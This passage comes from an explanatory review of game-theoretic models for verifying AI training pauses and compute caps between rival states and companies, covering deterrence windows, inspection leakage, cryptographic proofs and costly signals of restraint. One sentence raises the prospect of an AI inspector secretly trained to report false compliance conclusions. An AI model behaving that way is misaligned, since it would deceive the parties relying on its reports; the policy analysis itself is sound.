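Even this maximum rate gives only a 49% chance of detection over a 12-month window. The countries can agree to a pause when the rate needed to deter cheating is no higher than the rate they will pay for. With these payoffs, that requires a response window of at least 6.9 months.

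### Why the window shrinks

Gan measures the follower's opportunity to cheat by how long the follower would need to overtake a paused leader. The follower advances through its own research and by absorbing the leader's ideas. Absorption slows as the gap closes, so a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up. Gan treats this catch-up time, minus any delay in restarting, as the time the leader has to respond.

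During the pause, both sides' AI systems stay as they are, but the stock of chips keeps growing. In the model, compute doubles every six months, and research capacity, which grows with the square root of compute, doubles every year. A secret project that starts later therefore has more chips at the outset and needs less time to reach the same paused frontier.

| Month of the pause in which cheating starts | Response window (months) | Findings per month needed | Payoff from cooperation after paying for monitoring |
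|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The detection probability needed to deter cheating stays at 32% throughout, but the verifier has less and less time to reach it. At month 24, monitoring could still deter the follower, but it would cost so much that both countries would be better off racing.

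A fixed time limit for detecting violations would also fail. Ten months would be fast enough at the start of the pause, but too slow for a violation that began a year into it.

How long the countries can sustain cooperation during a 36-month pause depends on the cost of monitoring and on how quickly the leader restarts after a finding.

| Cost of monitoring | No delay | One-month delay | Two-month delay |
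|---|---|---|---|
| Half the baseline | Month 31.8 | Month 30.6 | Month 25.4 |
| Baseline | Month 18.9 | Month 14.8 | Month 10.9 |
| Double the baseline | Never starts | Never starts | Never starts |

At half the cost and with no delay, cooperation lasts as long as the model applies. After month 31.8, the pause would end before the follower could overtake the leader.

The delay columns show the effect of time spent checking an alarm. At the baseline cost, cooperation would end eight months earlier if the leader needed two months to confirm a finding and persuade its government to act.

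How fast compute grows matters about as much. If compute doubles every three months, cooperation ends at month 10.9. If compute stopped growing, the window would stop shrinking in this model, which is another argument for the hardwired pause on making training chips. Better training methods could still shorten the window, because they would also let a secret project advance faster.

An agreement can also last longer if it makes a pause more valuable. Gan considers a rule that requires the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, with inspectors checking both. If the rule reduces the chance of catastrophe during cooperation from 10% to 6.8%, cooperation lasts until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9. Each country then has more to lose from cheating and is willing to pay more for monitoring.

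### Rivals that are nearly equal

The 12-month window depends on the follower getting 81% of its initial progress from the leader's ideas. A follower that relies more on its own research catches up faster, because its progress does not slow as the gap closes. If it gets only 41% of its initial progress from the leader's ideas, it catches up in 7.6 months, and cooperation ends at month 2.5. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, so cooperation never starts at the baseline cost, though it could start at half that cost.

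If the countries are equally capable, whichever cheats takes the lead immediately. Monitoring can then deter cheating only if a small lead is not enough to win. Gan finds that cooperation never starts if a lead of six months of full-speed progress is enough to win. Cooperation lasts until month 12.4 if winning requires a 12-month lead, and until month 22.8 if it requires an 18-month lead.

The same formula roughly estimates what A, B and C would need. With a racing company's payoffs, ξ is ln[(5 − 1) ÷ (3 − 1)], or 0.69. If the other companies can respond until B's forbidden run passes 10^27 FLOP, the window is the time B needs to reach the cap.

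| Chips B uses for the forbidden run | Time to reach the cap | Findings per month needed |
|---|---|---|
| 79,000 | 12 months | 0.06 |
| 290,000 | 100 days | 0.21 |
| 580,000 | 50 days | 0.42 |

A bigger diversion gives monitors less time to detect it but produces more evidence. Taking all 580,000 declared chips from customers would be obvious within days, whereas 79,000 hidden chips might run for months unnoticed. The slower run could therefore be harder to deter, even though deterring it requires a much lower monitoring rate.

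### Whether a rival would really restart

All these results assume that a country that discovers a violation will respond. By then, it has paid for monitoring and the agreement has failed. It can restart its own programme and get R, or keep waiting and get S. The threat to restart is credible only if R is greater than S.

In Gan's example, R is 1.0 and S is 0.6. Restarting recovers half of strategic control. That half is worth 2, and the chance of survival is 60%, so the expected gain is 1.2. But the country also spends 0.6 more on development and loses 0.2 because a second racer makes survival less likely.

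The result reverses if a race is dangerous enough. Once the chance of catastrophe in a race exceeds 53%, with the other numbers unchanged, a country would rather wait than restart. A follower that knew this could cheat openly, and no amount of monitoring would deter it.

This is a serious problem for Gan's scenario. His game assumes milder risks than the simulation that supplies its catch-up times, where a race from the start ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. With the simulation's risks, the leader would not restart during the first six months of the pause. Safety research then makes a race survivable enough for the threat of restarting to work, but at the baseline cost, cooperation lasts only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If he instead sets the risk of full-speed development at 25%, neither country will pay for monitoring beyond the first few days, because racing is much less frightening.

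A threat to resume racing is therefore credible only if both governments fear a race enough to want an agreement but not so much that they would refuse to race again. A penalty that hurt only the violator, such as cutting off its supply of chips, would not have this problem. Gan's model does not include such penalties. It also has a single round of decisions, so it can't show how the parties might punish cheating over many rounds.

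### How far to trust the dates

*Agreements Have a Clock* is a working paper by Gan alone, who used the AI system Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the simulation code. The deterrence and participation bounds follow from simple arithmetic. The estimates in months are much less certain, because they depend on payoffs that Gan chose. He says no evidence guides the values of survival and control. If control were worth 8 instead of 4, cooperation would end at about month 11. The follower's lag and its 12-month catch-up time come from judgements by the AI Futures Project.

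Gan also treats even a temporary loss of the lead as decisive. In his simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts at month 36 and still reaches the most advanced level of AI first. If all that mattered were reaching that level first, the follower would gain nothing decisive by cheating. The model therefore applies to cases where a temporary lead is dangerous in itself, for example because a country could use it to attack.

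In the model, each country knows the other's payoffs, and every finding is true and public. If compliant countries also faced a 5% chance of a false finding that triggered a race, the threshold would rise from 32% to 35%, and the agreement would sometimes collapse by mistake. The model includes the resources spent on monitoring but not the secrets that inspectors might learn. Including that harm to security would reduce what the countries gain from cooperating and shorten the agreement. However, Gan notes that the prospect of repeated renewals could make cooperation easier. Even when monitoring satisfies both of his bounds, mutual racing remains an equilibrium, as it did for the cautious companies.

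The most useful result is probably that a verification system good enough when a pause begins may not be good enough two years later, even if nobody has cheated and the visible gap between the countries hasn't changed.

### When a pause needs no threat

Gan assumes that each country would rather cheat than pause if it could get away with it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when this would stop being true. In its model, two states choose once between racing to superintelligence and pausing temporarily to maximise safety, with no inspections or penalties.

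A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Both states lose K (C in the paper) in a catastrophe, which can exceed the value of winning. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, while a state that pauses can still win later without that risk. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but by less when the technology is more uncertain.

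Take two equally capable states with W at 1 and an uncertainty of 0.1. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, which is worth 0.5. A state that races while the other pauses wins 82% of the time, so its expected payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × K). This drops below 0.5 when K exceeds about 1.6. Beyond that point, a state has no reason to cheat on a rival that is really pausing. To pause even while its rival races, it needs a K of about 8.9. The formulas give these thresholds for equally capable states:

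| Winner's advantage (W) | Technological uncertainty | K needed to pause if the rival pauses | K needed to pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Below the lower threshold, both states race, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. Above the higher threshold, both pause (Safe Harmony). Between the two thresholds, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause and races otherwise (Trust). A fourth case, Subversion, arises when one state is far ahead. For example, a leader with a 95% chance of winning an equal contest pauses whatever its rival does, while the rival keeps racing unless K exceeds about 3.9.

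Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest and is becoming more plausible as concern about AI grows. The first conclusion follows from their assumptions. Their evidence for the second is open letters, opinion polls and new government institutes, mostly from 2023 and 2024, which don't measure how a government weighs catastrophe against victory. The 15% risk is an assumption informed by surveys in which researchers disagreed widely. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published a call to prohibit superintelligence in 2025.

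The countries in Gan's model resemble the racing companies described earlier, so monitoring has to make cheating unprofitable. States in the Trust case resemble the cautious companies, so inspection only has to convince each state that the other has stopped. How sure each state must be depends on K. For equal states with W at 1 and an uncertainty of 0.1, if a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good, a state should pause if it is at least 79% sure that its rival is pausing. If a catastrophe is five times as bad, the state only needs to be 20% sure.

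## What inspection reveals besides compliance

Gan's model leaves out the secrets that inspectors might learn. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this exposure is the main obstacle to arms control, because evidence that a state is complying can also help its rival defeat it. They call this the transparency–security trade-off. Their model leaves out the financial cost of inspections, so deals in it never fail because inspections are too expensive.

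### Open or closed to inspection

In the model, state B may arm and state A may monitor B. In each period they divide something worth 1. A either makes B an offer or takes a costly action, such as an attack, sanctions or an arms race. B decides whether to be open or closed to inspection, then accepts or rejects the offer. After accepting, B can spend k on trying to arm. The attempt succeeds with probability λ, and A learns of a success at once. A notices a failed attempt with probability q, which is higher when B is open. There are no false alarms.

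Without a deal, B arms and stays closed, even though A knows that it is arming. A either tolerates this or responds with a race or a war. Coe and Vaynman explain in their appendix that B's secrecy protects its prospects in a conflict. A compliant state may refuse to admit inspectors for the same reason, so a refusal is weak evidence of cheating.

In a deal, A makes B better offers and B does not arm. If A catches B cheating, both go back to behaving as they would without a deal. A deal without inspections is possible if

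d × [λ + (1 − λ) × q] × S ≥ d × λ × (W − P) − k

- d is the weight of the next period's payoffs relative to this period's.
- S is the surplus, or everything the two states have to share minus what each would get if the deal collapsed. It is the most that A can offer B as a reward.
- The square bracket is the chance that cheating costs B this reward, because the attempt either succeeds or fails and A notices.
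- W is what B can expect once it is armed, and P is what it gets if A catches and punishes it.
- k is the cost of the attempt.

The left side is what B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. Suppose d is 0.9, which makes everything the states will ever share worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 10. A race leaves each state with 4.5 and wastes the remaining 1. An attempt to arm uses up 0.3 and has a 20% chance of raising B's share to 8.5. The condition then requires q to be at least 33%. If A can notice only 10% of failed attempts from outside, the states need inspections.

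### Why both requirements can fail together

A deal with inspections has to meet the same condition, with the higher q that inspections allow. It also has to meet a second one, which rearranges to

X + [λ × W + (1 − λ) × R − k ÷ d] ≤ T

X is what A could get by starting a conflict or a race using what its inspectors had learned. The bracketed term is what B could get by expelling the inspectors and arming, with R as its fallback if the first attempt fails. T is the total available for the states to share. Each state must get at least as much from the deal as from abandoning it, so X and the bracketed term cannot add up to more than T.

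In the example, R is 4.5 and the bracket comes to 4.97, so X can be at most 5.03. A race was worth 4.5 to A before any inspections, so the deal fails if inspectors learn enough to raise that value by more than 0.53. Leaks also make B harder to deter, because A demands more for staying in the deal and has less left to reward B with.

The table assumes that A gains in a race exactly what B loses, and that A detects 10% of failed attempts without inspections.

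| A's gain in a race for every 10 points of detection that inspections add | Lowest detection probability that deters B | Highest detection probability before A has learned too much |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 41% | 63% |
| 0.2 | 57% | 37% |

No level of inspection works in the last row. B would still cheat at 37%, and A would know enough at 57% to prefer a race. Both states would be better off if B stayed unarmed, but they cannot agree on how to check that it has.

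The first row illustrates that if inspections leak nothing, a deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat and however slowly A would respond. With perfect monitoring, A would see B start to arm and respond just as it would have without a deal, so signing leaves A no worse off. In this model, deals fail only because A cannot promise not to exploit what it learns.

### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

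Coe and Vaynman tested the model on three settings that differ widely in period, weapons and type of state. The arms races in these settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries.

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, planning to resume them once sanctions ended, but it obstructed inspections until the US invaded in 2003. Inspectors needed to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to question the Special Security Office, which had concealed the programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the same office protected him from assassination. The US was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, he and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. US leaders mostly interpreted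 the obstruction as proof that Iraq had weapons.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build in an open dockyard, so spies and newspapers could verify the naval treaties. Conscripts and civilian aircraft factories could quickly be put to military use, so verifying limits on armies and air forces would have required inspectors. Britain refused to admit them, partly because they would have discovered what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised to defend France against Germany, and France would have learned that Britain lacked the forces to do so. An AI company whose next model was going badly might have a similar reason to keep out inspectors.

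The closest comparison is the Cold War negotiation over the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, because it failed and then succeeded. The 1987 treaty eliminated a class of missiles on mobile launchers, which satellites could not track reliably. In the first round of talks, the US proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections, then realised it could not accept them at its own factories. In the second round, it proposed access to a single production site, with a sensor that would identify banned missiles without revealing the design of others. The Soviet Union could have hidden some violations from this system, but both sides considered it good enough.

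These records are strong evidence that governments saw the trade-off and acted on it, but weaker evidence of how often it decides the outcome. Coe and Vaynman selected the settings instead of sampling all failed negotiations, and the 40% measures the size of the arms races, not the share that the trade-off explains. Officials can also exaggerate the danger. Soviet leaders eventually concluded that their military opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The claim that full inspections would have prevented the Iraq war assumes that the US wanted to remove Saddam mainly because of his weapons.

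Vaynman's later work also gives different explanations for two of the cases. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but the US and the Soviet Union agreed on limits in the 1970s. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, attribute it to changes in the missiles, which had moved into underground silos and no longer looked like space rockets. In either case, the US could by then verify compliance from outside. For the INF Treaty, *Enemies in Agreement* emphasises political change in both countries, which made each less certain that the other would cheat and so more willing to risk a deal with intrusive monitoring.

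### Where AI chips fit

Vaynman and Volpe ask which technologies make the trade-off severe. Distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, determines how much monitoring a deal needs. Integration, or how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, determines how many other secrets an inspector might come across. Their dataset covers 24 types of weapon or weapon platform, some of which change category over time.

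| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles after 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements with outside observation or limited access |
| Hard to distinguish | Production of nuclear fuel: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, biotechnology and modern space technology: almost no agreements |

The last category, which is called the dead zone, covers technologies whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and that are closely tied to other military activity. The US and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, so verifying a ban required close inspection, which the US feared would expose its most sensitive satellites. The one agreement in this category, the Biological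 Weapons Convention, had major verification problems. Nuclear fuel plants are also hard to distinguish from weapons facilities, but they are separate from other military activity, so inspecting them reveals less about it. In 1967, West German officials worried that inspectors would steal nuclear technology but did not mention any wider threat to the country's security.

AI chips seem closest to the dead zone, because the same chips can train a model, serve customers or support an army. But the dataset leaves out components such as microprocessors, so applying its pattern to chips is an extrapolation. A training run near the cap also has some of a battleship's advantages, since it takes months and needs a very large installation. For this reason, *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), an essay in the online magazine War on the Rocks, places frontier computing somewhere between missile silos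 and biotechnology.

### What a rival could take from an AI inspection

Suppose the inspectors who check B's compliance pass on everything they see to A.

| What they might learn | Which checks could expose it | What it would be worth to A |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Re-running parts of a training run | A finished model without the training. B's declared run took 174,000 chips 100 days. |
| Training methods | Reading code, interviewing researchers | B's technique that halves the compute for a given result would help A as much as doubling its chips. |
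| Training data | Loading the records for a re-run | Material for better models, and clues to what B is planning |
| Cluster design | Site visits, network taps | Raising A's efficiency from 30% to 40% of nominal speed would give it a third more compute from the same chips. |
| Capacity and schedule | Chip counts, activity logs, power readings | A forecast of B's next model and of how fast B could race |
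| Security weaknesses | Building plans, camera positions, site visits | A way to steal everything above, or to sabotage the site |

The weights may be the easiest of these secrets to protect, because they are a huge file and guards can watch for anyone copying it. An inspector can, however, remember a training method after leaving. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes interviewing researchers about what they have worked on, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows inspectors to do with staff at chemical plants. Such interviews would be difficult to hold without discussing methods.

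For companies, the trade-off could be worse than in Coe and Vaynman's model, where leaked information matters only if it changes what each side could gain by abandoning the deal. Company A could use company B's technique in its own permitted runs and win B's customers while both kept to the cap. For states, Daley is more concerned about chips that do several jobs. An inspector checking one training run could discover which data centres support intelligence work and how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power.

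### Limiting what inspectors learn

Inspectors may need only a yes-or-no answer. The banned Soviet SS-20 missile had the same first stage as the permitted SS-25, and inspectors under the INF Treaty told them apart by their neutron readings, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026). *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) proposed a test for nuclear warheads that gives inspectors only the counts they need to accept or reject one. A full spectrum would contain so much data that it would be hard to prove it held no secrets.

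For A, B and C, the equivalent is a report that no run has passed 10^27 FLOP. Each such answer reveals at most one bit of information, but a verifier who could choose a new threshold for each question could pick out one value from about a million with 20 answers. The parties should therefore fix the question in advance. They also have to decide what happens after a failed check. If a damaged file makes an accurate record fail, B may have to open its data centre to show that it complied, and a hostile verifier could invent failures to gain access.

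*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) studies AI systems in which sealed hardware hides users' data from the company running the model. It warns that the outputs may still reveal more than intended and argues that users should be able to inspect every disclosure. A similar rule here would let B read each report before the verifier received it. B could then hold back a damaging report, so the verifier would have to treat a missing report as an alarm.

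**Neutral facilities.** The jointly inspected data centre that Harack and colleagues propose would keep B's records away from A's staff. But it would hold every party's secrets, making it an attractive target for spies, and each party would have to trust that the building's equipment kept no copies. To reduce how much shared equipment the parties must trust, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that records a cluster's incoming and outgoing traffic for later checks. The design does not address undeclared chips, and someone still has to analyse the recordings.

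The parties can also keep other secrets away from the inspected sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends building AI data centres apart from other data centres and from sensitive military installations. That works for new buildings, but B's existing sites would still host both training and work for customers.

Third-party inspectors chosen by both sides could see everything and report only whether B complied. Coe and Vaynman accept that this would remove the trade-off in principle. In practice, A may fear that the inspectors will overlook violations, while B may fear that A has recruited some of them. The CIA's penetration of the inspection teams in Iraq suggests that B's fear is reasonable. Even a loyal inspector would remember B's technique after taking a job at C, and passing such details between competitors could break competition law.

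Industry may object to inspections before they begin. In the 1990s, US drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites this episode and recommends inspecting only the largest AI clusters. That would expose fewer sites, but companies keep their most valuable work on the largest clusters.

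An AI system could replace the human inspector. *Mechanisms to Verify* suggests that such a system could review sensitive material and reveal only its conclusion, but calls the idea under-explored. The parties could erase the system afterwards, whereas a human inspector would remember the material. However, they would first have to agree on a system that neither could have trained to report false conclusions.

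**Proofs that reveal only compliance.** *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) defines a zero-knowledge proof as one from which the verifier learns nothing about the hidden data beyond what the claim itself reveals. A claim that B's run used between 5 and 6 × 10^26 FLOP, for example, still gives A a good deal of information.

The other difficulty is speed. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing proof systems can take hundreds of seconds for a single answer from a model with billions of weights. In the paper's faster method, the operator commits to a record of the computation and then opens a few randomly chosen entries. Unless further cryptography hides those entries, the verifier sees small pieces of the model's internal work, so part of the speedup comes from giving up some secrecy.

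### Better monitoring and greater exposure

Daley argues that these problems reinforce one another. He imagines an agreement that requires the US and China to declare every training run above a certain size and let the other side monitor it. The dialogue that the two countries agreed on in September 2026 is far more modest, with no means of verification or enforcement, as War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* points out. In Daley's imagined agreement, a cycle could develop:

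1. The monitored country fears what its rival could infer from the data, so it provides less.
2. The rival becomes less certain that the country is complying.
3. Opponents of the agreement use this uncertainty to demand stronger proof.
4. Stronger proof requires more intrusive monitoring, which increases the original fear.

Better AI analysis can speed up this cycle. The tools that find a forbidden run can also combine harmless-looking reports with satellite images, power use and job advertisements to work out a laboratory's schedule. The monitored country also has to consider what future tools could extract from data its rival has stored.

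In the numerical example, the prospects for a deal would not get worse if new tools increased detection and leakage in the same proportion. If leakage grew twice as much as detection, the states would move from the second row of the table to the third, and a deal would become impossible. But the same tools might also help A see more from outside. If they raised its probability of detection without inspections from 10% to 25%, a deal would become possible again even at the higher rate of leakage, with detection between 42% and 52%. If they raised it to 33%, the states would need no inspections. Better monitoring can therefore make things worse, as Daley says, but it does not have to. He offers no measurements of either effect for AI.

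Cryptography could eventually stop the cycle at the first step for declared work, because a proof that leaks nothing puts the states in the first row. But even a perfect proof about B's 580,000 declared chips would give A no information about the 40,000 that the sales records left unexplained. To look for those, the verifier needs purchase records, building plans and visits, which reveal B's capacity and security. With cryptography, B would risk revealing where it keeps its chips instead of how it trains its models. That may be better for a company, since researchers can already trace most AI chips to their owners. A government with chips on military bases might consider their location the more important secret.

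A proof also cannot settle how much risk is acceptable. In 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the US wanted seven. Daley notes that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. Opponents of a ban also emphasised that a country could muffle an explosion in a large underground cavity. This was possible, but they relied on the most favourable assumptions about how well it would work. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests. In *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), Panda and James McKeon also consider politics the main obstacle to nuclear verification. Coe and Vaynman think the politics is difficult largely because the trade-off is severe. If they are right, safer inspections would make agreement easier. Narrower inspections helped to end the deadlock over the INF Treaty, which supports their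 view.

Daley's remedy is to make monitoring "filterable", so that B can check what the system collected, kept and disclosed. He cites research that measured and reduced such leaks in six limited tasks, but calls it conjecture that this could work against a hostile state. He also wants rivals to test monitoring equipment together before they negotiate. An international group of scientists did this for two decades for the nuclear test ban, and Daley thinks an AI version would need much shorter cycles.

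## Judging and signalling intentions

Monitoring equipment can only record what B's chips have done, even if rivals have tested it together. A therefore cannot use it to tell whether B plans to break the agreement once B can cheat unnoticed or get too far ahead for anyone to respond in time.

Good monitoring can make B's intentions harder to judge. If the chance of detection is high enough to deter both cautious and racing companies from cheating, both comply, so a clean record doesn't change A's belief about which type B is. With weak monitoring, a racing company would cheat, so A could learn something about B's type from its compliance, but A would be less sure that B had complied.

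In a pooling equilibrium every type acts alike, while in a separating equilibrium each type acts differently, so others can work out a party's type from what it does. Some equilibria fall in between. In one equilibrium of *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025), normal senders who have seen alarming signs sometimes give something up to reassure a rival, and hostile senders imitate them often enough to keep the rival close to distrusting them.

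### Signals that a racing company would not copy

Either type can easily claim good intentions, so B has to send a costly signal by doing something that a racing company would be unwilling to do. How much B gives up matters less than how much the types differ in their willingness to give it up. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) finds that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

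A hypothetical trial pause shows how this could work with the cautious and racing companies described at the start. A and B each believe that the other is cautious with probability p = 0.4, which is too low for either to keep the cap in a single round. They divide the agreement into two stages, the first of which is a trial that carries a share s of the total payoffs. Cautious companies keep to the trial and racing companies break it. Both companies keep the cap in the second stage only if both kept to the trial.

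- A cautious company is willing to start the trial if s is at most 2p, or 80%.
- A racing company breaks the trial, instead of faking restraint until the second stage, if s is at least 4p ÷ (1 + 5p), or 53%.

A trial with between 53% and 80% of the stakes therefore separates racing companies from cautious ones. In a smaller trial, a racing company would comply, win its rival's trust and then cheat in the second stage. In a larger one, a cautious company would have too much to lose to a racing rival. When p is below 20%, no trial size works.

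The trial can separate racing companies from cautious ones because a racing company gives up more by keeping to it. Against a cautious rival, a racing company gets 3 if it keeps to the trial and 5 if it doesn't, while a cautious company gets 3 if it keeps to the trial and 2 if it doesn't. Each company must also be able to see whether the other has kept to the trial.

Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments. They describe the same balance: the sender must give up enough to make a signal credible, but not so much that sending it is too risky. The signals changed behaviour in the directions the model predicts, but a laboratory game can't show how large a first step a government or an AI company would accept.

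### Four kinds of cost

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguishes two ways to make a signal costly. A leader can sink costs, by incurring an unrecoverable expense now, or tie hands, by arranging to suffer later for breaking a commitment. A public threat, for example, ties a leader's hands if voters would punish the leader for backing down. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though the ability to do so creates a greater initial risk of war than sinking costs does.

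Real signals often combine the two. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev, 2005) points out that mobilising an army costs money whether or not war follows, and also improves the odds of winning a war. Bluffing becomes possible once a model includes both effects.

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two kinds of cost by considering when a party incurs a cost separately from whether that cost depends on its later conduct. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

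| | The party pays whatever it does later | What the party pays depends on whether it keeps its word |
|---|---|---|
| It pays now | Sunk cost: B scraps a half-trained model | Reducible cost: B pays a deposit and gets it back by complying |
| It pays later | Installment cost: B agrees to fund inspectors for five years | Tied hands: B will lose customers if it breaks a public promise |

In Quek's experiments, all four kinds of cost made a signal more credible when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did so when it was low.

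### Promising not to use an advantage

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) apply the four signals to a harder problem than keeping a training cap. The United States may develop AI powerful enough to give it a decisive strategic advantage, which would let it prevail over every rival indefinitely. Patell and Guest think this may not be technically possible, but a rival that believed it was possible might attack first. They ask how the US could show that it would not use the advantage to threaten other countries' survival.

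Their game has four steps.

1. Chance makes the leading state restrained or aggressive. Only that state learns its type, though its rival knows the probabilities.
2. The leading state chooses how costly a signal to send.
3. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive war.
4. If there is no war, the leading state gains the advantage and decides whether to exploit it.

Suppose each state would lose 2 in a war. An aggressive state would gain 5 by exploiting the advantage, a restrained state would gain nothing by doing so, and the rival would lose 10 if exploited. The rival therefore attacks if it thinks the chance of exploitation is above 20%.

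A sunk cost cannot reassure the rival. A restrained state would accept a loss of up to 2 to avoid the war, but an aggressive one would accept up to 7, because peace also gives it the chance to exploit its advantage. An aggressive state will therefore copy any sunk-cost signal that a restrained state is willing to send. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

With tied hands, the leading state incurs a penalty only if it exploits the advantage. If that penalty is at least 5, even an aggressive state does better by holding back. Because both types accept the commitment and keep it, the rival still can't tell them apart but no longer needs to. A reducible cost of 5 works the same way.

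| Signal | Can it reveal the leading state's type? | Can it stop an aggressive state from exploiting its advantage? |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | No | No |
| Installment cost | No | No |
| Tied hands or reducible cost | Only if an aggressive state would rather fight now than leave its advantage unused | Yes, if the cost is at least as large as the gain from exploitation |

The exception in the last row applies when an aggressive state fears that holding back would let a rival catch up. It might then refuse a commitment if the penalty for breaking it were large enough. But the rival would respond to the refusal by attacking, so refusing would reveal that the state is aggressive and also cause the war that the signal was meant to prevent.

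### Why promises may not last

Patell and Guest identify two problems that are especially severe for powerful AI. One is that power may shift, so a penalty that looks large today may be trivial to a state that has since become much richer and stronger. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign rival, especially if the US benefited, and other countries might no longer be able to punish the US at all.

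The other is the type shift, in which a new government may want different things, or a restrained government may change its mind once it can dominate others. In the hypothetical numbers, the rival would attack if it saw more than a 20% chance that a restrained state would turn aggressive and exploit its advantage. Patell and Guest's use of this threshold for their tied-hands agreement seems too pessimistic, because a government that turned aggressive would still keep its promise if the penalty for breaking it outweighed the gain from exploitation. The promise would fail only if the new government valued dominance more than its predecessors expected, or if the penalty had become too weak.

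They suggest several ways to discourage the US from breaking the promise. The US could give Congress more control over decisions to use force, or make its military AI systems follow published rules on respecting other countries' sovereignty. It could also put assets in escrow with a third party and forfeit them if it breaks its word. AI chips might suit this purpose. The US could house them in a country it does not control and keep using them remotely, while the host could seize or destroy them after a breach.

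If the US got its escrowed assets back on a fixed date, it could wait until then to break its promise. A deposit large enough to matter might be politically impossible, and a state with a decisive advantage might take it back by force. Some reassurances could also backfire. Special rules for AI-derived weapons, for example, may lead other states to think that such weapons are about to appear.

Reassuring the rival is easier if it is uncertain. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60% chance that the US would gain it first if so, and a 50% chance that the US would then exploit it. The combined chance is 15%, below the 20% that would provoke an attack. Modest reassurances might then be enough to keep the rival's estimate below 20%, and they would only need to last until the rival caught up, if it expected to do so.

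### An agreement with two types of party

Parties to a training agreement can also use monitoring to make up for a lack of trust, but they have to decide which type of party to design it for. The following hypothetical calculation uses the payoffs from Gan's two-country model, in which joint restraint is worth 2.5, a race 1.0, and waiting while the other side breaks out 0.6.

Suppose four-fifths of parties are ordinary and value a successful breakout at 3.2, as in Gan's main case. The other fifth are tempted and value it at 4.0, but are otherwise the same. Nobody can tell the types apart, and the response window is 12 months.

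Deterring a tempted party as well requires a detection probability of at least (4.0 − 2.5) ÷ (4.0 − 1.0), or 50%. That takes 0.058 findings per month, which lowers each party's payoff by 1.56, to 0.94. A race is worth 1.0, so both types refuse to join.

The parties could instead tolerate the tempted type and monitor only enough to deter ordinary parties. An ordinary party that complies then expects

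0.8 × 2.5 + 0.2 × [q × 1.0 + (1 − q) × 0.6]

because one partner in five will be cheating. If it cheats as well, it expects

0.8 × [(1 − q) × 3.2 + q × 1.0] + 0.2 × 1.0

These are equal when q is about 35%. The threshold is higher than the 32% in the one-type model because a complying party now risks being left behind by a cheat.

| | Monitoring that deters both types | Monitoring that deters only ordinary parties |
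|---|---|---|
| Detection probability | 50% | 35% |
| Findings per month | 0.058 | 0.036 |
| Ordinary party's payoff after paying for monitoring | 0.94 | 1.19 |
| Tempted party's payoff after paying for monitoring | 0.94 | 1.60 |
| Result | Nobody joins | Both types join, and the tempted type cheats |

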